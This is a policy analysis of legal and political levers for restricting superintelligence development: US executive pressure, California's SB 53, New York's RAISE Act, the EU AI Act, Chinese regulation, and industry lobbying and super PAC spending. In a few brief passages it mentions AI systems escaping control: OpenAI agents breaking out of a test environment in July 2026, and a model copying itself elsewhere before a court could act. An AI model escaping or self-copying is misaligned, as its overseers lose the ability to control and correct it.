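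A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to a CNBC report that appears in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The official is right in the narrow sense that no rule requires a company to ask. But a company that knows it could lose its product overnight will ask anyway, and Conner's description fits what OpenAI did in June and July better than the official's does.

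The arrangement lacks most of the safeguards that make a licence tolerable, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner worries that a president could reward friends with early access, or hold back a rival of a company the president's family had invested in. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a model quickly, and wants Congress to put that power into law, subject to court review. In its statement, Anthropic similarly supports a government power to block "unsafe deployments" through a fair process set out in law.

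A president who wanted to keep a pledge could use this informal pressure on training as well. A private call to OpenAI hinting that its next release might be slow to clear would be hard to ignore. But this would work only on companies that need to release something, and only for as long as the president cared. Making limits on training compulsory by decree would probably bring an immediate court challenge, which is what Just Security predicted for mandatory permits when Trump signed the June order.

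### California and New York

The states have gone further than Congress in writing duties into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
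- publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it;
- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Every developer the law covers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and lists a model escaping its developer's control as a possible cause.

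SB 53 therefore covers what happens inside the company, which the federal framework hardly does. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wants mandatory incident reporting, a power to investigate and more visibility into internal use, because voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Of these, California has mandatory incident reporting and some visibility into internal use. Its officials learn about a dangerous training run if the company describes it honestly, but they can't forbid it.

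California law requires a company to comply with its own framework, so a voluntary promise to halt development when a model crosses some threshold becomes enforceable. But the company chooses the threshold and can change it, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for a breach is at most $1 million, or about 0.003% of the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was seeking in a single funding round in September.

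New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, a new office to oversee developers and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a company to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated that clause out of the final text. Even with the clause, a company could have trained such a model and kept it.

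### The day after a pledge

If the president announced that the United States would let nobody under its law develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that people could control it, but Congress had passed no law on the matter, the announcement would not change any company's legal duties.

A president who ordered OpenAI to stop training in order to honour an international promise would have a weak case under two Supreme Court rulings. In 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court held that he could not do so, even in wartime, without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 2008 it held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, although the judgment was binding on the United States.

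OpenAI could go on building its automated researcher, start a larger training run, and put thousands of copies of the resulting model to work on the next one. It would still have to follow its published framework in California and keep up the monitoring it promised in the White House accord, but the accord sets no point at which a company must stop. The government could delay the launch of the finished system. That might not hurt OpenAI much, because a company can earn money from weaker models while using its best one for in-house research. Controls on release alone therefore encourage the hoarding that Zuckerberg warned about.

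Meta could devote as much computing power as it likes to self-improving systems while still selling its personal assistants. It could also give its models away. Export rules generally don't apply to published software, so the Commerce Department would have to write to Meta before the models were released. A letter sent afterwards would achieve very little, although Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work further up the supply chain. A rule against publishing might also face a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and advises designing any licensing scheme as though they were.

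Governments' existing powers would affect Safe Superintelligence the least of the three companies, because it has no launch to delay, no customers to cut off and no commitments under the White House accord. It has raised more than $7 billion but sells no product. California's SB 53 measures a company's size by revenue, so Safe Superintelligence almost certainly does not have to publish a framework or send the state its internal risk assessments. If it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report critical incidents. Below that threshold, it would have no obligations under SB 53.

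So Safe Superintelligence could lawfully train a system that beat every human at everything and run it on its own computers, without telling anyone unless something went badly wrong. The pledge forbids this. A threshold based on computing power or money raised would suit the pledge better than one based on revenue, which picks out the wrong companies. A revenue threshold is a sensible way to spare start-ups from paperwork when the concern is products used by millions of people.

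### Europe's rules start at the market

The European Union's AI Act has tougher penalties than any American law on frontier models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $100 billion could be fined $3 billion, 3,000 times the Californian maximum. The Commission can also tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are public and a court can review them, both of which critics of the June letter wanted in Washington.

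The Act's rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, not to research, testing and development before that point. The rules affect a company that plans to sell in Europe somewhat earlier, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. It will also build the model with the later inspection in mind. But a company that keeps a model for its own research, and offers Europeans nothing based on it, can largely ignore the Act. Just before the June order, the Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. European officials were relying on the company's consent to examine the model, which few people in Europe could use.

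If the EU made a pledge, it could bar the sale and use of American superintelligence within its borders. It would need a new law to stop a European laboratory from training a superintelligence, and even then it could not stop an American laboratory.

### China's rules and China's grip

China's written rules have the same gap. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to that public, so Alibaba could train a superintelligence for internal use without breaching the measures.

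In practice, Chinese officials can stop Alibaba without a rule on training. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of its financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies, including Alibaba, to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. AI training depends on chips, and an American agency would have struggled to give a domestic buyer an equivalent instruction.

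A week or so after those reports, Alibaba's chief executive named artificial superintelligence as the company's goal. Beijing could have objected but let him continue, so it seems content with the ambition for now. The same power over companies would let Beijing easily carry out or drop a pledge, without a vote and perhaps without an announcement. Outsiders would have to infer the change from chip purchases and researchers' movements.

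Some Americans fear that Washington is drifting towards China's model. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, notes that China's government can veto the AI products its citizens use, and warns that vetting before release would let a president extract concessions from the companies. This is a fair objection to the secret American system, but a weaker one to a statute that limited officials to a few stated grounds, because American companies could go to an independent court if an official exceeded them, and China's companies cannot.

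### Whether a company could leave

A company that expected enforcement might try to train its models in another country. It would need to move model weights, people and computing power, and the United States has a different kind of control over each.

Model weights are the easiest thing to stop a company from moving abroad. Copying them from California to a foreign data centre is an export in the ordinary sense, so Commerce would not have to stretch the law as it did in June. But it would have to act before the weights were copied. The Biden administration wrote a general rule for the weights of advanced models in January 2025, along with limits on how many chips each country could buy, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use a holding category in its control list for new technologies that have no entry yet. Speed would matter because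 a company may already have a foreign branch. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has an office in Tel Aviv as well as one in Palo Alto.

The US government has less power over people. Since October 2022 Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip-making in China, and American engineers left Chinese plants when the rule took effect. But the law behind that rule concerns weapons and foreign military intelligence. Officials could argue that it also covers a superintelligence project in a friendly country, but a judge might disagree.

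Computing power is the main limit on a company that moves abroad, because Washington can stop American chip makers from supplying its new country. The US government did something similar to China in April 2025, when it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip there. Nvidia warned of losses of up to $5.5 billion.

That would stop the largest developers, but a smaller one could rent chips. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of capacity, would take a little under five months. Many cloud companies outside the United States could supply that many chips, and a foreign company could also rent chips in Texas. Commerce has long held that using a computer remotely is not an export, so the renter would not need a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, which would change this, was still before Congress when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.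 If Commerce now says that remote access is an export, as it assumed in its June letter, it can close that route without waiting for Congress, but it will have to win the court case it avoided in the summer.

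## How industry lobbying shapes what governments promise

Congress could close most of the gaps in Washington's power over AI companies, but the companies are lobbying Congress about what the law should say. Pressure at home also limits what a government can promise abroad. The standard account of this is the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), which described international bargaining as a two-level game. A negotiator has to reach a deal with other governments and win approval for it at home from legislators, voters and organised interests. Putnam called the deals that could win approval at home the win-set. Two governments can agree only on a deal within both their win-sets.

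Suppose AI agreements are rated from 0, which limits nothing, to 10, which immediately halts all frontier training. Suppose also that China will restrain its companies only if the United States accepts at least a 5. An American treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, and the 67th most willing senator will accept anything up to a 6, so the two sides can settle on a 5 or a 6. If lobbyists persuade that one senator to accept nothing above a 4, no deal is possible, even though the other 66 have not changed their minds.

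Putnam noticed that a small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature will accept nothing more. In the example, China might settle for a 4 if it wanted a deal badly enough. But a small win-set also gives the other side more reason to doubt that the promise will survive at home.

How many people lobbyists must persuade depends on the form of the pledge. A president can make a declaration alone. A statute needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Forty-one senators can normally stop a statute, 34 can stop a treaty, and the president can stop all three. Trump already opposes restraint, so companies have almost no need to lobby against an American declaration for now. Lobbying matters more for the laws Congress might pass and for what a later president could promise.

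Lobbying can affect a pledge in four ways:

- **Whether a government makes it.** Opponents may keep it off the agenda altogether.
- **Its wording.** A promise to prevent superintelligence may become a promise to manage its risks.
- **Its legal force.** A ban may become a voluntary commitment, or a rule with a trivial fine.
- **Its timing.** A strict law may take effect after the companies have built what it forbids.

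A company that fails to stop a pledge can still gain a great deal from the other three.

### What the companies spend on lobbying

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The campaign group Issue One compiled the 2025 figures below from those filings in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except for Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 column sums first-quarter figures from the campaign group Tech Oversight and second-quarter figures from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

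| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $5.6 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $2.6 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.6 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

Anthropic, which asks for regulation, spent more on lobbying in six months than in the whole of 2025, and much more than OpenAI. Meta's spending has hardly changed. It spent another $5.9 million from July to September, the most of any big technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

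Estimates of AI companies' lobbying spending vary by source. Axios put Google's second-quarter spending at $3.57 million, while Issue One put Alphabet's at $5.3 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies $6.1 million for the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in Issue One's figures. The most likely reason is that the groups treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Both groups' figures show spending rising.

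The six companies spent about $64 million on lobbying in 2025, a small sum for their size and roughly 0.2% of what OpenAI was seeking in a single funding round this autumn. They spent even less on lobbying over superintelligence rules, though nobody outside the companies knows how much, because a filing lists the subjects a company lobbied on but not which side it took. Axios found that Meta lobbied on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy in the second quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same months lists twelve bills by number, on subjects such as chip exports, children's use of chatbots, military AI and jobs. None is about limiting what a company may train. But Sanders and Casar had not yet announced their ban, and the report's general heading, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could cover almost anything.

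Spending totals also don't measure access to officials. Issue One points out that Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen sit on the White House's AI advisory council, and that the White House intervened to keep Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from having to testify at a July Senate hearing on child safety. An executive who can speak directly to the president has less need for a lobbyist. But access has limits, since Anthropic's lobbyists reported contacts with the White House and the Commerce Department in the same quarter that Commerce forced the company's best models offline.

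### The political committees and the November elections

The companies and their owners have spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. By late September AI companies and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by Campaign Legal Center. It argues that they were copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to deter regulation.

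Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its biggest donors, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

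Public First, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, half of it in late July, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). The $40 million is about thirteen times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in 2025. Meta runs its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, and has pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them, according to Issue One. Those committees concentrate on state politics, where most of the binding rules have come from.

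The two networks spent on opposite sides of the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Stan puts Public First's spending in support of Bores at about $15 million, while Earle, writing in September, put spending by Anthropic-affiliated groups at $10 million. Despite the higher spending on his side, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

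The AI industry's political spending had poor results in the November general election. AI committees spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the cycle. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general election. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

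Molly White, who tracks technology money in elections, reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Most of the money came from cryptocurrency firms, so this is only rough evidence about AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how a committee can lose close races and still advertise a high success rate. The main cryptocurrency network backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

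Her explanation of why the success rate matters is directly relevant to win-sets. Much of the committees' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A senator who expects $10 million to be spent against them in the next primary may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar, and no filing would record it. The November results should reduce that fear, at least among senators who interpret them as White does. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the next House campaign begins almost immediately.

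### Overriding state laws

The industry's clearest request to Congress has been for pre-emption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amelia Minkin of Issue One describes the ban as heavily backed by the industry. Eight of the largest technology firms spent $36 million on lobbying in the first half of that year. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

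Lobbying and conviction both contributed to that defeat. Republican governors and state attorneys general objected to losing their powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, then dropped it and helped lead the effort to strike the ban out. Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a 2024 state law against AI imitations of singers' voices, and its lobbying helped defeat a ban that another industry had lobbied for.

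In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Issue One overstates the order's effect by calling it a moratorium on AI regulation. A president cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect the next month.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then wrote a narrower proposal. Their discussion draft of 2 June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It would exempt laws of general application and laws about a model's use after deployment, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

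In exchange, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to submit to audits by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. These developers would face penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million, far more than California's maximum. The draft would also protect employees who report violations.

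The text would create two problems even for a government that wanted to keep a pledge. The override covers development, which a pledge has to restrict, so no state could forbid a company to train a superintelligence. Auditors would also judge a developer's safeguards by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could pass that test with a system that nobody knew how to control, if it expected large enough benefits, such as cures for many diseases. The *Statement on Superintelligence* does not let expected benefits make up for a lack of control.

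If Congress had enacted the draft early in 2027, the override would have lasted until early 2030, almost two years after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. But Congress had not passed a pre-emption law by early December.

Lobbying does not explain all of this. Obernolte co-chaired a House task force on AI in 2024, before Leading the Future existed, and many lawmakers who take no AI money think fifty sets of rules for one product are a bad idea. The industry wanted a broad ten-year ban on state AI laws. After a year of lobbying, it had a draft of a three-year ban that covered only development and came with federal audits. Money seems to have kept the proposal under discussion, while other lawmakers' objections determined how much of it remained.

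### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that did not yet have a number. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to write enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

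Warner asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly, without a vote, unless a senator objects. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected and blocked the request. Because any senator could have done the same, Warner can hardly have expected to succeed. The episode shows what one committee chairman thought, but not how a majority would have voted.

Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the "patchwork of state laws", and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the safety concerns and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

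Cruz's reasons match what Leading the Future asks for on state laws, but he had held these views for some time. Donors may support him because he already agrees with them, rather than having supplied his reasons. He led the fight for the ten-year ban in 2025, and that September he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Differences within his party also suggest conviction. On the same day, Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, called in the Washington Post for mandatory testing before deployment, and Senator Thom Tillis suggested starting with rules that the industry was willing to impose on itself. Tillis had cast the single vote for keeping the 2025 ban.

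The accord probably did more than lobbying to reduce the pressure on Congress that day. After the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" and would not commit to legislation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

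Warner's bill would not have fulfilled a pledge not to build superintelligence in any case. Its best-known requirement, the 45 days' access, applies only to models a company plans to release. The board's security standards might also have covered work inside a laboratory, depending on how the board wrote them.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates, who usually consider Anthropic the most sympathetic of the large developers, called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported their complaints in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators of a company's models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent.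 The bill would also override some state laws.

Each of these provisions affects a law's legal force more than its public description. A politician could truthfully say that the resulting law lets the government stop dangerous AI. But the "imminent" standard is very hard to meet for a system whose abilities nobody has measured, and by the time the evidence satisfied a judge, the model might have copied itself elsewhere. Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which also overrides state laws, at least requires its auditors to hold a licence.

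Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Six weeks later, in his November plan, Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training. The backlash may have pushed him further, though in September he had already called for governments to help set the pace.

The gap between Anthropic's public position and its private draft has two possible explanations. A cynic would say that the company wants a reputation for supporting regulation without having to be regulated. Alternatively, Anthropic may have written a bill that it thought Congress could pass at the time. Seventeen days before the leak, Cruz had said publicly that he wanted judges involved and state laws dealt with, and he might have accepted a bill that did both. In Putnam's terms, the company would have been aiming inside the win-set and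 hoping to widen it later. If that was the plan, it depended on a Republican Senate majority that no longer exists, and there is now much less reason to accept such a weak test.

### How much lobbying changes

Researchers have studied influence over AI policy mostly by asking people who observe it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine information management. The experts worried most about regulation that was missing, weak, or favoured some goals over others. The study provides a useful list of channels, several of which involve no spending that a lobbying filing would record. But interviews with 17 people cannot establish how often the channels work, and people who study capture may be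 quick to see it.

For *Generative Influence* (2026), Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched five years of disclosures for lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. According to the group's summary, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, more than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025, up nearly 170% in three years. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million for the year. Software companies employed only 30% of the lobbyists Public Citizen counted. The figures are a poor measure of lobbying on superintelligence, because a hospital chain asking for money to buy diagnostic software counts the same as OpenAI asking for pre-emption.

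Better evidence of cause and effect comes from outside AI. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment, published in 2016, in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, senior officials took the meeting three to four times as often. Donors therefore got more access to officials, but the experiment did not test whether that access changed any votes.

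Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). On most of them policy had not changed after four years, and the side with more money did not reliably win. The side defending existing policy had the advantage. In AI that helps the companies, because existing federal policy allows them to train the models they choose, and campaigners for a pledge have to change the law.

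Lobbying can also be worth paying for when it barely changes a bill's chance of passing. The economist Karam Kang (2016) studied energy bills in Congress and estimated that lobbying had a very small effect on whether a bill became law, yet earned companies an average return of over 130%. If a ban on superintelligence would cost a developer $10 billion, cutting the chance of its passing by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10 million to that developer, more than three times OpenAI's lobbying budget for 2025.

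### An industry that resisted inspectors and one that accepted a ban

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add the inspections that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked. Member countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits from international inspectors. The American drug industry feared that inspectors could take trade secrets, since a sample from a fermentation tank might reveal years of research. Its trade association lobbied against routine visits, and American negotiators resisted them too.

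On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said it would not catch cheats and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". Without American support, the negotiation collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The drug companies were only one cause of the rejection. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had its own reasons to keep visitors out, and the Bush administration disliked arms control treaties in general. Lobbying gave a respectable argument to people who already wanted to reject the draft. Negotiators had also weakened the visits to satisfy industry, which let American officials complain that the visits were too weak to work.

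Lobbying could weaken a pledge on superintelligence in the same way, because AI companies and the security services both have secrets to keep from Chinese inspectors. If both ask for the same exemption, a president will find it difficult to refuse.

Chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention even though its inspectors visit their plants. They did so partly because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms would have lost exports if the Senate had refused to ratify it. Governments could give AI companies a similar reason to support a treaty on superintelligence by letting only its members buy advanced chips.

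The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, won the support of the industry it restricted. DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), with about a quarter of the world market. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and for the next decade DuPont and its trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, opposed further controls. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it could accept a limit on growth in CFC production, and DuPont supported international controls. A year later governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 in March 1988. That same month, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over populated regions, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

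Historians disagree about why. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, stressed the science and the diplomacy. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that DuPont saw a commercial advantage in leading the move to substitutes, which would sell for more. The threat of American regulation mattered under either explanation. Environmentalists had sued to make the government act under the Clean Air Act, and a firm that expected limits at home had good reason to want them imposed on European and Japanese rivals too.

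AI companies have some of the same reasons DuPont had to support limits. State laws and the Sanders bill make national limits more likely, and the largest developers say they would accept a slower pace if it applied to everyone. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on what investors expect their future models to do. DuPont also changed its position as a substitute was becoming feasible. The closest equivalent for AI would be powerful, profitable systems that people can reliably control, which is one more reason for governments to fund early research on how to control such systems.

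The Montreal Protocol also offers an argument against federal pre-emption of state AI rules. DuPont wanted a treaty partly because domestic rules looked unavoidable. If Congress removed the threat of state rules without putting anything strong in their place, AI companies would lose one of their main reasons to accept a national or international limit.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Critics of Anthropic argue that its lobbying is just as self-interested as the other side's. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle. Economists have taken this idea seriously since George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 0.02% at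 one with $25 billion.

The proposed bills mostly avoid burdening new firms. In the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the audits apply only above $500 million in revenue, and a company below $50 million does not count as a frontier developer, however large its models. Those exemptions are broad enough that they would cover Safe Superintelligence. Firms just above a threshold have the most to fear, and they could reasonably ask for a fee that rises with revenue.

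Large companies are also on both sides of the dispute over AI rules. Brockman and the founders of a venture capital firm with billions under management fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against rules that supposedly entrench large companies. Goldman quoted Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who noted that Leading the Future was attacking politicians for policies OpenAI had begun to endorse. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's ideas on auditing and incident reporting, and hoped the company would stop punishing the people who turned such ideas into law.

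A strict pledge could also be accused of protecting the leading AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban all training above a certain size but let companies keep selling the models they already had. Anthropic and OpenAI would then own the best models anyone could legally sell, possibly for decades, because no newcomer could train a better one. Campaigners for a ban seldom discuss this defect, which governments could fix by requiring the owners to license those models at a regulated price. The defect does not suggest that the companies are secretly behind the idea, though. None of the large developers supports a prohibition, and a frozen market would be worth less to them than the growth they have promised investors.

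A company's motives are a poor guide to whether its proposal is good. DuPont stood to gain from replacing CFCs, and replacing them has helped the ozone layer recover. It is more useful to ask who would have to change their conduct. Amodei's proposed compulsory wait would require more of Anthropic than his proposed audits would.

### What voters say they want

Polls show strong public opposition to the companies' position. In the Future of Life Institute's American poll, 64% favoured waiting. In a YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI early in 2025, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter" than humans, and 9% trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest on regulation. According to a figure cited by Issue One, roughly 80% of Americans support AI safety rules even if they slow development.

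Both polls on superintelligence came from groups that campaign against it, and both were done before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026. The breach has probably increased opposition to superintelligence. But neither poll included a choice between a ban and letting China build superintelligence first. Opponents of a ban would present that choice in a campaign, and support for the ban would very likely fall.

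Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million shows that this is no longer true. The two sides differ more in how much they care than in how much money they have. A company with billions at stake will follow every clause of a bill, while a voter who would like superintelligence banned may never learn how a senator voted. This difference is central to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 theory of interest groups, which holds that small groups with a lot to gain organise easily, while large groups in which each member gains a little do not.

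The November results suggest that voters can overcome industry lobbying when AI affects their daily lives. According to Stan, they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. But people voted about electricity bills, water and noise, which gives the members they elected no mandate on recursive self-improvement. A moratorium on data centres would also slow frontier training, and it might be easier to pass than a bill on superintelligence.

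Even a sympathetic Congress would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto (290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate). An override would need many Republicans, so Hawley's support for mandatory testing and the Republican votes Casar hopes to win for a narrow bill on self-improvement matter more than the size of the Democratic majority. Lobbyists trying to stop a law and campaigners trying to pass one can now focus on a small number of senators.
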